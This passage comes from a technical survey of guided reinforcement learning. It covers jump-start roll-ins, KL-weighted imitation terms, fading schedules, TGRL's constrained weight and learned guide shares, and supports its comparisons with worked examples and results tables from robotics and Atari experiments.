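With ε-greedy exploration, S states, A actions and N episodes, the right-hand side is of order C·H^(7/3)·(SA/N)^(1/3), so N has to grow in proportion to C³·H⁷·S·A to reach a fixed accuracy. This is polynomial in the horizon H, whereas ε-greedy exploration without a guide can need exponentially many samples.

The bound is loose, though. With 20 junctions, H⁷ alone is over a billion, far more than the million attempts random search needs. The constant C can also grow exponentially with H. A guide that picks exits at random has C = 2¹⁹ in the corridor. If the guide never visits a state that the optimal policy needs, no finite C exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

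*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that a guide trained by ordinary cloning can fail to cover the demonstrator's actions, and later reinforcement learning needs that coverage. The paper instead trains the policy on the range of behaviour that is plausible given the demonstrations. The resulting policy starts out no worse than an ordinary clone, and it improved more under reinforcement learning, both in simulation and on real robots.

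### What the 2023 experiments found

Uchendu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a robot arm that worked from camera images and a four-legged robot walking through mazes. The arm earned a reward only if it was holding an object above a bin at the end of the episode. Its guide was trained to imitate successful demonstrations, and the learner could train for up to 100,000 steps. In the mazes, the guide came from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded steps without acting, and the learner trained for a million steps. The last column below shows results for the same learning algorithm and data without a roll-in.

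| Task and data | Shrinking h | Random h | No roll-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp any object, 20 demonstrations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Grasp any object, 20,000 demonstrations | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Grasp a named object, 20 demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Medium maze, 100,000 recorded steps | 86.7 | 56.2 | 32.8 |
| Medium maze, 1 million recorded steps | 91.1 | 87.8 | 92.8 |

The grasping figures are success rates over three runs, and the maze figures are scores out of 100 over twenty runs. With 20 demonstrations, the clone grasped an object in 19% of attempts, and AW-Opt, an algorithm designed to fine-tune policies trained on recorded data, succeeded in 33%. A poor guide was still enough to train a good learner. The method's advantage nearly disappeared when data was plentiful, presumably because the other methods no longer had to search for the reward. On a door-opening task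 with the full dataset, the method made performance worse, scoring 28.5 compared with 50.2 without a roll-in.

Copying a guide's networks into the learner seems to be a handicap when those networks were trained on little data, even if their policy is useful as a guide. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, a learner that started from scratch with the guide's help scored about 87, while one that started with copies of the guide's actor and critic scored about 22. With a million recorded steps, the two scored about the same in the medium maze, and copying did better in a larger maze, 72 against 63.

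Choosing h at random came within 0.02 of the curriculum in both grasping tasks with 20 demonstrations, and did slightly better than the curriculum with more demonstrations of the named object. Uchendu and colleagues infer that most of the benefit may come from the states the guide reaches rather than their order. If so, a designer could skip the tolerance and the repeated measurements. However, the order appears to matter when the route is long and the guide is unreliable. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, random h scored 30 points less than the curriculum, and its results varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 against 4.

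Another test supports the claim that a guide can help even when its actions are wrong. The guide for grasping named objects was a policy that grasped some object 90% of the time, but the named one only 5% of the time. It worked slightly less well than a guide trained on the actual task, and much better than no guide.

### When to hand over

The tolerance in step 4 controls how quickly the guide hands over to the learner, and it is hard to choose. If it is too large, the learner takes over more of the episode before it has mastered its current part. Uchendu and colleagues tried nine combinations of tolerance and averaging window in one of the large mazes, and the final scores ranged from 47 to 80. They ran each combination only once, so some of that spread is probably due to chance.

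In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) found a more systematic difficulty on simulated walking and running tasks, where near-optimal guides needed a small tolerance and mediocre ones a larger one. The difference matters because the performance of good policies can fall furthest. When they fine-tuned pre-trained policies with soft actor-critic and no roll-in, returns in two of three tasks fell to nearly the level of random behaviour before recovering. More cautious algorithms avoided most of the fall but learned slowly. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can try out several tolerances on a hospital's heating system while patients are in the building.

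Automatic Jump-Start is a version of the method without the tolerance. A separate critic, trained on the recorded data and updated during training, estimates how well each combination of guide and learner would perform. Its estimates are less noisy than an average of five returns. The learner gets more steps when the estimate for the combined policy is higher than the estimate for the guide. The guide also keeps learning, with a cautious algorithm. Across nine combinations of task and dataset, the agent improved about as much as with soft actor-critic and lost much less performance during training.

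In Wang and colleagues' example runs, the learner quickly took over from a mediocre guide. With a near-optimal guide, it controlled fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each episode by the end of training. Relying on a strong guide is sensible during training, but the resulting agent still depends on it.

Both versions decide when to hand over control based on performance, regardless of whether the guide is competent in the current state. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes poor results with the original method to this. Uchendu and colleagues themselves warn that a deliberately unhelpful guide can make learning slower than it would be with random exploration.

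The method also does not use any critic that comes with the guide. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the same pre-trained actor as their own warm-start method, it matched that method on robotic-hand tasks but did clearly worse in the mazes and the kitchen. They suspect that the missing critic explains the gap. Jump-starting therefore looks most useful when only a policy is available, as with a hand-tuned controller, or when there is too little data to train a reliable critic.

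### Starting from vision-language-action models

Since 2024, general-purpose robot models have become a common source of guides. Moroncelli and colleagues use one of these, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns images and instructions into arm movements. They call their method "jump-starting", although the guide never moves the robot and only adds the angular imitation term to a PPO learner's training.

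The learner queries its guide, a VLA model, on at most a fifth of the steps. As rewards improve, it makes fewer queries and the imitation term gets less weight. Once rewards have risen steadily for several rounds and the gain exceeds a fixed threshold, the learner trains without the guide from then on. The researchers set that threshold after seeing that runs below it were usually stuck, while runs above it kept improving. They caution that the rule may be unreliable in very noisy tasks.

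The guide in the main experiments succeeded in about 40% of its attempts. The tests covered nine versions of simulated tasks such as picking up, pushing or poking a cube, with simplified rewards and six runs each. Within a fixed number of steps, the guided learner averaged 78.1% success, against 34.2% for PPO alone. A version that penalised squared distance instead of the angle averaged 35.3%, so most of the gain came from the form of the imitation term. On one pick-and-place task, however, the angular version reached 39%, plain PPO 45% and the squared-distance version 87%, all with very wide error margins.

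Moroncelli and colleagues also report that a guide with a 10% success rate sped up learning, and conclude that the guide's own performance is not critical. But it seemed to matter in their experiments with episodes ten times as long, at least when a squared-distance penalty stayed on throughout training. In that setup, the success rate was 40% with the better guide, 8% with the weaker one, and 0% with PPO alone.

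On a real arm, the trained learner lifted objects in 70% of trials and picked and placed them in 80%, compared with 47% and 40% for the VLA model. The learner turned a peg upright in only 20%. The learner worked from object positions, which came from the simulator during training and from an object detector on the real arm. This form of jump-starting shortens the search for reward, but it does not give the agent a good start because the guide never acts.

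Other groups get sensible early behaviour by keeping the VLA model in control and learning a small correction to its actions. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the correction starts at almost zero, and the critic adapts to the VLA model's performance before the critic and the correction train together. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), the critic also compares the corrected action with the original at every step, so that unreliable corrections do not spoil the robot's existing skill. This check resembles the rule in IBRL and may have the same weakness.

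All of these methods depend on the guide getting close to success. If a VLA model never completes the task, small random changes to its movements rarely help, because they produce only slight variations on the same failure. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) changes the model's prompt instead. A second model uses a video of the attempt to identify what went wrong and rewrites the prompt, which then stays fixed for a whole episode. Reinforcement learning could then find successful policies even from starting points that had earned no reward.

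At the other extreme, a single demonstration can serve as the guide. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded one successful movement of a real robot arm. During training, the system steered the arm back whenever it strayed more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recording, unless that meant going backwards. If the arm got stuck near the object, the system moved it to a safe point and replayed part of the recording. These takeovers stopped permanently after the first successful episode with fewer than ten.

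After eight minutes of training with Liu and colleagues' method, the arm inserted a USB plug in 50 out of 50 attempts. SERL, which their method builds on, had 20 demonstrations and no takeovers, and it succeeded in 20 out of 50. For a power plug, their method succeeded in all 50 attempts and SERL in none. Every episode in these comparisons started from the same arrangement, which suits a guide that consists of one recorded path.

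## How much do results depend on the guidance weight?

An imitation term allows the learner to deviate from its guide but penalises it for doing so, and the guidance weight β sets the size of the penalty. Even in a single decision, the learner's behaviour can depend sharply on β.

Suppose the learner chooses once between action A, which earns 0.6, and action B, which earns 1.0. The guide picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so it earns 0.64 on average. The learner picks B with probability q, and it maximises

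0.6·(1 − q) + 1.0·q − β·KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = q·ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.9).

It is zero if the learner copies the guide's probabilities and grows as the two move apart. At the best q, the extra reward from raising q slightly equals the extra penalty:

0.4 = β·[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(0.1/0.9)].

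Solving for the odds of B to A gives

q/(1 − q) = (1/9)·e^(0.4/β).

| β | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 1.00 |

The learner hardly differs from the guide when the guidance weight β is 1, and almost ignores the guide when β is 0.05. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles the probability of the better action.

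The smallest weight performs best here only because the learner uses the true rewards. In training, it uses the critic's estimates instead. Suppose B really earns 0.2, but an untrained critic estimates its reward at 1.0. The probabilities in the table stay the same, so a learner with β = 0.05 still takes B 99.7% of the time, even though B is now the bad action, and one with β = 1 takes it 14% of the time. This is the usual argument for a heavy weight early in training and a light one later.

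### Why a weight does not carry over between tasks

Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing about which action is better, but it changes the balance with the penalty:

10·r − β·KL = 10·(r − (β/10)·KL).

If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the learner behaves as if β were a tenth of its value. With β = 1, it picks B 86% of the time instead of 14%. A weight that works in a game scored in single points may therefore do almost nothing in a game scored in thousands.

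The right weight depends on the gap between the returns of competing actions, so the overall size of the rewards is also a poor indication of it. For the robot going round the table, the short route's discounted return is only 0.017 higher than the long one's. If the guide prefers the long route nine times out of ten, a learner with β = 0.1 takes the short one only 12% of the time. To raise that to 86%, β would have to be about 0.004.

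The effect of a given β can also depend on the direction of the KL divergence. Some methods average over the guide's choices instead of the learner's, which penalises the learner for making any of the guide's usual actions very unlikely. In the one-step example, switching to this direction raises the probability of B from 45% to 59% at β = 0.2, but lowers it from 99.7% to 89% at β = 0.05.

Some designers rescale the two parts of the objective to deal with this. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. They had 25 recorded demonstrations of each task. At iteration k, the weight on imitating them was

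0.1 · 0.95^k · A_max,

where A_max is the largest advantage in the current batch of experience. An action's advantage is the extra return it brings compared with the policy's average in that state. If all rewards grow tenfold, so do the advantages and the weight, and the balance stays the same. The factor 0.95^k halves the weight about every 14 iterations, on the reasoning that the demonstrations are at least as good as the policy's own actions at first but not later.

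Rajeswaran and colleagues used the same two numbers, 0.1 and 0.95, for all four tasks and report that performance was not very sensitive to either. This is the best evidence that a fading weight can be easy to set. But the tasks had a lot in common, including the same hand, two-second episodes and successful demonstrations.

On a more varied set of tasks, rescaling did not remove the need for tuning. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search*, used a planner as the guide for 21 Atari games. The planner, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out sequences of actions in a model of the game before recommending an action. They divided the reward part of the actor's objective by its average size, so a given weight should have had roughly the same effect in every game. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

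A weight of 0.7, the largest tested, gave the best score in seven games, 0.5 and 0.3 in five each, and 0.1 in three, and one game was a tie. In *Breakout*, the score rose from 7 at a weight of 0.1 to 162 at 0.7. In *Crazy Climber*, it fell from about 75,000 at 0.1 to 43,000 at 0.7. The overall score, on a scale where 1 is human level, was 0.92 without a guide, 1.29 with a weight of 0.7 in every game, and 1.47 with the weight tuned separately for each game. Some of the gain from separate tuning is probably luck, because picking the highest of four noisy scores tends to overstate how good a setting is. *Crazy Climber* also did worse at 0.3 than at either 0.1 or 0.5, which looks more like noise than a real effect of the weight.

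In these games, the guide's strength often did not indicate the right weight. In *Frostbite*, an agent trained only to copy the planner scored 89 and the unguided learner scored 2,421, yet the heaviest weight gave the best score, 3,588. One likely reason is that the planner uses the learner's own networks to evaluate positions, so it improves as the learner does.

### Fading the guide out on a schedule

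*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest comparison of constant and fading weights. The learner played 30 games in simulated 3D worlds, and its guide was a smaller network that had already trained on the same games. The learner chose every action in the game, and at each state it reached, an imitation term rewarded it for giving high probability to the guide's actions.

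The experiments compared constant weights with weights that decreased linearly to zero. In the table below, total guidance is the average weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, over which it applied. Scores are percentages of human performance, capped at 100 for each game.

| Weight | Total guidance | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
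| No guide | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |

After a billion frames, all the guided learners were within about two points of each other and well ahead of the unguided one. By the end, the guided learners were 20 points apart, so a designer who compared weights in short trial runs would have learned almost nothing about which to use.

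The final scores closely track the total amount of guidance, whether it came from a high starting weight or a slow decline. Totals of up to 1 gave scores of about 60, and larger totals gave lower scores. With the two constant weights, the learner finished just above its guide's score of 39.7. Two of the fading schedules finished slightly below the unguided learner, although a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

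Schmitt and colleagues also used population-based training to find the schedule. Several learners train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, each learner is compared with another picked at random, and if the other is clearly better, the learner copies its network and settings. Small random changes to the settings then keep the search going. The guidance weight fell to almost nothing after about two billion frames, and the final score was 56.9, below the three best hand-written schedules and above the other three.

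The population removes the need to guess a schedule, but it requires training several learners at once. In this experiment, each learner had its own graphics processor and 150 copies of the simulator. In another experiment, each game had its own guide, and the search could set each guide's weight separately. One guide had failed to learn its game, a laser-tag match against a single opponent, and its weight soon went to zero. On average, however, separate weights were hardly better than one shared weight that changed over time.

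### Choosing how long the guide stays in control

The same question arises when the guide acts during training, but the designer then schedules the guide share p, the fraction of training time in which the guide has control. Affinita and colleagues tested lowering p linearly from 1 to 0 over 1, 2.5 or 5 million of 20 million steps. They split each episode into short blocks. The guide acted for the whole block with probability p; otherwise the learner did. The learner also imitated the guide on the guide's blocks.

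The table gives the average final return as a fraction of the best that any method in the study reached on each task.

| Tasks | 1 million | 2.5 million | 5 million | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control (11) | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.807 |
| Turning objects with a finger (3) | 0.891 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| Locomotion (11) | 0.726 | 0.683 | 0.718 | 0.730 |
| Grid mazes (9) | 0.771 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.336 |

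No single schedule was best everywhere. In the simple control tasks, a longer handover slowed learning but made no difference to the final return. The median number of steps to reach 75% of the best return rose from 3.3 million with the shortest schedule to 5.0 million with the longest.

In the mazes, the best handover length seems to have depended on how good the guide was. In the largest maze of one type, where the guide scored 0.83 out of 1, the learner's final score rose from 0 to 0.46 to 0.77 as the handover grew longer. In a maze with lava, where the guide scored only 0.15, the learner's score went from 0.56 to 0.64, then fell to 0.45 with the longest handover. A long handover makes sense with a good guide, but a designer often doesn't know in advance how the guide compares with what the learner could achieve.

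The locomotion results are more worrying, because all three schedules did slightly worse on average than learning without a guide. Much of the shortfall came from simulated humanoids. On the standing-up task, the unguided learner reached a return of 936 and the guide 273, while the learners on all three schedules finished at about 35. The cause is unclear. All three schedules begin with the guide in complete control, so the learner initially gets no experience of its own actions, but this was also true in tasks where the schedules worked well.

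The imitation weight also needed tuning. Affinita and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on six tasks, using a version of the method that adjusts the guide share during training. With weights of 0 and 0.01, the learner's return stayed near zero on three humanoid tasks. With a weight of 1, its return stayed close to the guide's when spinning an object with a finger, and it did worse on the humanoid tasks than with 0.1. The weight hardly mattered on the other two tasks. They chose 0.1 for the control tasks and 1 for the mazes.

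### Is a limit on actions easier to set?

Daoudi and colleagues argue that the perturbation bound Φ is much easier to choose than β. They compared the two on three tasks without safety constraints: swinging a ball into a cup, moving a point to a small target, and pushing a block into a chasm so the agent can cross. The guides were agents whose training had stopped halfway. For the imitation term, they varied the starting β and the factor by which it shrank every 50,000 steps.

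The imitation term led quickly to a nearly optimal policy when its schedule was suitable, but with other schedules the guided learner did worse than an unguided one, most visibly on the point-to-target task. Results varied much less with Φ. Even Φ = 1.5, which leaves the guide little influence, helped in the early stages, and at worst the agent did as well as an unguided one.

This is to be expected because Φ is in the same units as the actions, so multiplying the rewards by ten does not change how far the agent can move from the guide. If wheel speeds run from −1 to 1, any sensible Φ lies between 0 and 2. No such range limits β, and its useful values can differ by factors of hundreds between tasks.

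However, the sweep probably makes Φ look safer than it is. Daoudi and colleagues separately tested strict action guidance, which is the same design with Φ set to 0. They measured the average return over all of training as a fraction of the best return observed. On the chasm task, strict guidance scored 0.38 and the best Φ scored 0.85, so performance must drop somewhere between that Φ and zero. If the guide is poor, a small Φ is as harmful as a large β.

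Scores varied most erratically with β on the point-to-target task, where guidance also helped little. The best schedule for β scored 0.71, while the best Φ and the unguided agent both scored 0.72. It is less impressive that scores varied little with Φ on this task, since even the best setting brought no gain over the whole run.

COSIL, a method from 2022, has the user choose a target distance between the learner and the guide instead of choosing β. Like the adaptive weight that Ramirez and colleagues recommend, β then changes during training, to hold the learner at that distance. The target doesn't have to be adjusted for the scale of the rewards, so in the one-step example, a target KL of 0.4 gives B a probability of about 45% at any reward scale.

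The designer still has to pick the target, and the right one depends on how wrong the guide is. In the example, a learner that always chooses B is at a distance of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 from the guide. If the guide chose B half the time, the distance would be only ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried eight targets for COSIL on each of four tasks. With the best target for each task, COSIL did about as well as their own method on three of the four. Their method adjusts the weight automatically and used the same settings for every task. Averaged over all eight targets, COSIL did much worse. A designer with enough computing time can search for the best target, which would take 40 training runs per task at five runs per target. A designer who has to guess should expect a result closer to the average.

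### What does "robust to tuning" mean?

A method's average result over several guidance weights, and how sensitive it appears to the weight, depend on which weights are tested. In the one-step example, weights of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give average rewards from 0.66 to 1.00, so the method looks sensitive. It would look robust if researchers tested only 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, which all give about 1.00. When researchers sweep β over one range and Φ over another, one curve may be flatter because the method is better or because its range is narrower.

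The standard of comparison also matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Aware Guidance Injection for Recurrent MAPPO in Assembly-Line Disruption Recovery*, studied a simulated assembly line with five stations, each choosing among four ways of scheduling its work. They added guidance after training. The trained policy gives each option a score, the guide adds a bonus or penalty multiplied by a strength α, and the station takes the option with the highest total. A larger α therefore lets the guide override larger differences in the policy's scores.

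Without guidance, the line took an average of 6.99 time steps to clear its overdue jobs after a disruption. This fell to 6.04 with a guidance weight of α = 0.5 and 4.18 with α = 4, then rose to 4.70 with α = 5. The method is robust in the sense that every reported weight beat no guidance, but the weakest brought only a third of the improvement seen with α = 4. These tests used one random seed, which fixes the sequence of disruptions. The chosen weight of 4 also shortened recovery with two other seeds, from 9.64 to 5.82 steps and from 7.68 to 5.82, but on the same simulated line.

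For an engineer with a new machine, the most useful test is probably whether a setting fixed in advance works on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Few of these experiments come close to testing that. Arjonilla and colleagues used a single weight of 0.7, which improved on the unguided learner in 12 of 21 games, matched it in four and did worse in five, but they had picked 0.7 on those same games. It was also the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

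## Can the agent learn how much guidance to take?

Population-based training finds a guidance weight by training several learners in parallel. A single learner could adjust its own weight if training produced a running measure of whether the guide still helps. Shenfeld and colleagues' 2023 method, TGRL (teacher-guided reinforcement learning), gets this measure by training a second policy without the guide's advice and comparing the two. The method Affinita and colleagues published in October 2026 has the guide and learner take turns within each episode and compares their rewards.

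### Comparing the learner with one that only sees rewards

TGRL starts from the usual combined objective. Let J(π) be the learner's expected return on the task and K(π) its expected total disagreement with the guide, discounted like the rewards. The learner maximises J(π) − α·K(π), where α is a fixed weight, subject to the condition

J(π) ≥ J(π_R).

Here π_R is a policy trained on reward alone. The learner may therefore imitate the guide as long as it performs no worse than it would with plain reinforcement learning.

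The standard way to enforce such a condition is to add it to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

J(π) − α·K(π) + λ·[J(π) − J(π_R)].

Collecting the two J(π) terms and taking out a factor of 1 + λ gives

(1 + λ)·[J(π) − (α/(1 + λ))·K(π)] − λ·J(π_R).

For a given λ, neither the factor in front nor the last term affects which π is best. The learner is therefore solving an ordinary guided problem with guidance weight

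β = α/(1 + λ).

When λ is 0, β equals α, its largest possible value. As λ grows, β shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

The policy maximises this expression, and λ minimises it. The slope with respect to λ is the gap J(π) − J(π_R), so a small step downhill is

λ ← λ − η·[J(π) − J(π_R)],

with step size η and λ never allowed below 0. If the guided policy earns more than the reward-only one, λ falls and the guidance gets stronger. If it earns less, λ rises and the guidance gets weaker. The paper's pseudocode prints a plus sign in this update, which would strengthen the guidance whenever it was doing harm, but its derivation has the minus sign.

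In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, no penalty weight leads to the right answer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that their problem has no such gap between the constrained version and the version with a multiplier, provided that rewards and disagreement are bounded. They clip the disagreement to keep it bounded, since it would otherwise be infinite for an action the guide never takes. The proof assumes a free choice among all policies, so it does not guarantee that gradient steps on a neural network will find the solution.

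Measuring the gap J(π) − J(π_R) directly would take many episodes with each policy. TGRL estimates it from stored experience instead. Let b be the mixture of past policies that produced the stored data. By a standard result, J(b) − J(π) equals the expected sum of the discounted advantages A_π of b's actions, where A_π compares each action with what π would do on average. The same holds for π_R. Subtracting one equation from the other removes J(b):

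J(π) − J(π_R) = E_b[Σ_t γ^t·(A_{π_R}(s_t, a_t) − A_π(s_t, a_t))].

For example, if the stored actions earned 0.5 more than the reward-only policy would and 0.2 more than the guided policy would, then the guided policy earns 0.3 more than the reward-only one. The method then normalises this gap so that the same step size can work for tasks with very different rewards.

Shenfeld and colleagues use a single critic to estimate task reward for both policies, and train it to evaluate the guided one. The reward-only actor maximises this critic's estimate, while the guided actor gives up some of it to agree more closely with the guide. If both sets of advantages come from this critic, the comparison between the policies probably favours the reward-only one, and the guidance weight β would tend to fall during training even with a helpful guide. A fall in β is therefore weak evidence that the method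 has found the right time to reduce guidance.

### How well the comparison works

Each policy collects half of the training episodes, and both learn from all of them. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot that gets accurate position readings only on the lit side of a room, TGRL did worse when each policy learned only from its own episodes. A reward-only policy that can't learn from the guided policy's successes performs poorly, which makes the condition J(π) ≥ J(π_R) too easy to satisfy.

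Shenfeld and colleagues compared fixed and changing guidance weights on a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target angle by touch alone. The guide, which could see the pen, succeeded in 78% of attempts. The learner succeeded in 54% when it only copied the guide, 47% when it learned from reward alone, and 73% with TGRL. TGRL started with a high guidance weight and lowered it as the learner improved, and it finished with a higher success rate than any fixed weight in the comparison. On this task, adjusting the weight improved performance as well as saving the designer a search for a good fixed value.

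In a maze with lava, TGRL reached the same final performance from several starting values of λ. This is encouraging, but each of these ablations covers one task.

The method is weakest where the reward-only policy learns nothing. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and π_R never reaches it, the condition becomes J(π) ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies. The gap can't be negative, so λ can't rise, and β increases towards its maximum. That is reasonable while the learner is worse than the guide, but once it has caught up, nothing lowers β to let the learner improve further. The shared data makes this less likely, because π_R can learn from goals that the guided policy reached. In the lava maze, where reward alone led to no successes, TGRL succeeded 65% of the time with a guide that succeeded 40% of the time.

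Shenfeld and colleagues mention another way the learner can get stuck. If the best policy is very different from the guide's, the policies in between may perform worse than the guide, and the learner has no incentive to pass through them. Choosing a better weight for the guidance does not solve this, so they suggest adding rewards for exploration.

A suitable maximum weight α also depends on the scale of the rewards. The TGRL experiments all used α = 3, with λ starting at 9, so β started at 0.3. With much larger rewards, 3 might be too small, and TGRL can't raise the weight above α.

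On a real machine, the comparison may be the biggest drawback. Half of the episodes come from a policy trained without an imitation term, and early in training that policy behaves much like an untrained agent. TGRL therefore starts badly, however well it tunes the guidance.

A multiplier can also follow a signal that needs no extra policy. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a study of driving in traffic, uses the multiplier that enforces a safety limit to set the strength of the guidance as well. The less safely the learner drives, the more guidance it gets. But a safe learner may still have a lot to learn from the guide about driving efficiently.

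### Letting guide and learner take turns

Affinita and colleagues avoid the extra policy by making the comparison inside each episode. As in their hand-written schedules, each block lasts k steps and goes to the guide with probability p, but here training adjusts p by policy gradient, along with the learner's network.

To see which way p should move, let s be the state at the start of a block. Write Q_g(s) for the expected return if the guide plays this block, with later blocks still going to guide or learner at random, and Q_l(s) for the same quantity if the learner plays it. The value of the state is

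V(s) = p·Q_g(s) + (1 − p)·Q_l(s).

Raising p slightly makes the guide more likely to play this block and also every later one. Let s′ be the state at the start of the next block and Γ = γ^k the discount over one block. Then

dV(s)/dp = Q_g(s) − Q_l(s) + Γ·E[dV(s′)/dp].

The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one block later. Substituting repeatedly, from the start of the episode, gives

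dJ/dp = Σ_j Γ^j·E[Q_g(s_j) − Q_l(s_j)],

where s_j is the state at the start of block j. The gradient is therefore the gap between what a guide block and a learner block are worth, averaged over the states where blocks begin. Training raises p while the guide is ahead and lowers it when the learner is.

Only one of them plays any given block, so the algorithm estimates the gap from separate blocks. It scores each block by the rewards earned in it, plus the discounted critic's estimate for the state it ends in, minus the estimate for the state it started from. Guide blocks count with a factor of 1/p and learner blocks with −1/(1 − p). Suppose p = 0.25, guide blocks score 0.3 on average and learner blocks score −0.1. The average is

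0.25·4·0.3 + 0.75·(−4/3)·(−0.1) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4,

which is the gap between the two scores. The factors cancel out how often each of them plays.

The comparison is fair because whether the guide or the agent acts does not depend on the state. In jump-start learning, the guide always takes the opening steps, so a similar comparison would confuse the quality of the guide with the difficulty of those steps. The estimate also doesn't require action probabilities from the guide, so the guide can be any program that returns an action.

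### Why switching at every step hides the difference

With k = 1, the gradient formula still holds, but the gap is too small to measure. If the guide sets one good wheel speed and the learner then drives into a table, the good action makes almost no difference to the outcome. The estimate also depends heavily on the critic. With γ = 0.995, the value used on the control tasks, the critic's estimate for the state after a single step is weighted at 99.5%. After 100 steps the weight is 61%, and the score includes 100 steps of actual rewards.

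Longer blocks make the difference clearer but leave fewer blocks to compare. Let d(k) be the average gap between guide and learner blocks, divided by the standard deviation of the block scores. A batch of N steps contains N/k blocks, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is roughly

d(k)·√(N/k).

This example uses a batch of 10,000 steps and invented values of d. If d is 0.001 for single steps, the ratio is 0.1, which is useless. If d is 0.5 for blocks of 100 steps, there are 100 blocks and the ratio is 5. If d rises to 1 for blocks of 1,000 steps, only 10 blocks remain and the ratio drops to about 3.

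Affinita and colleagues measured d with an untrained learner and p fixed at 0.5. For single steps, d was close to zero or negative, so switching at every step could have pushed p the wrong way. On every task they measured, d grew with k. The ratio for a fixed amount of data peaked at blocks of roughly 75 to 300 steps, and they used blocks of 100 for the control tasks. A designer could repeat this measurement on a new task before training starts, but would have to run an untrained learner for a while.

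### Why using the guide needs a price

When the learner becomes as good as the guide, their blocks earn the same reward, so the gradient is zero. The guide share then stays at its current value, perhaps 0.4, and the learner never acts alone. The imitation term makes this more likely because it trains the learner to match the guide on the guide's blocks.

Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a price from the objective for p:

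J − c·σ·p,

where σ is the standard deviation of the block scores in the current batch. The guide now keeps its share only if it is ahead by more than a margin of c·σ. A tie is no longer enough. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both the gap and σ by ten, so the same c can serve tasks with different scales. If no rewards have arrived yet, σ should be close to zero and the price with it. This may be part of the reason why the method could use a guide that never reached the goal on one task.

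Without a penalty for using the guide (c = 0), p stayed above zero until the end of training on 13 of the 25 control tasks, which held the learner at the guide's level. Raising c from 0 to 3 moved the average end of guidance from 17.4 million steps to 0.6 million, out of 20 million. At c = 3, guidance often ended before it had helped much. Returns were highest at c = 0.3, which Affinita and colleagues then used for every task.

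The imitation term has its own weight and applies only to guide blocks, so it disappears when p reaches zero. The update for p omits this term because training could otherwise raise p just to produce more guide actions to imitate.

### What a learned share adds to a schedule

The learned share changed differently from task to task. It also depended on the guide, which a fixed schedule can't adjust to. On one balancing task, the share reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the guide was an accurate controller, and after 2.2 million when the controller's model was badly wrong. On the humanoid standing-up task, the learned share led to a return of 993, while all three linear schedules finished at about 35.

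That last comparison may exaggerate the benefit of learning p. The schedules began with the guide in control all the time, while the learned p started at 0.5 and could not exceed 0.7, so the learner experienced its own actions from the first episode. A schedule falling from 0.5 to zero would show how much of the improvement comes from this, but Affinita and colleagues don't report one. Starting at 0.5 also means that an untrained learner controls half of the early blocks, for 100 steps at a time, which rules the method out where those steps could damage the machine.

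TGRL and the learned share also measure slightly different things. TGRL estimates whether imitation has produced a better learner, which is what the designer wants to know, but it needs a reward-only policy that works. The block comparison takes fewer resources and uses more real rewards, but it measures whether the guide currently performs better than the learner. These can differ because a guide that performs poorly can still lead the learner to useful states, and the learner may be unable to reproduce an excellent guide's actions.

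### A separate weight for each state

A single number also averages over states where the guide is good and states where it is bad. Suppose a guide block is worth 1 more than a learner block in 40% of states and 1 less in the other 60%. The average gap is −0.2, so p falls to zero and the learner loses the guide even in the 40% of states where it helped. Shenfeld and colleagues leave a state-dependent weight to future work, though an earlier paper had already tried one.

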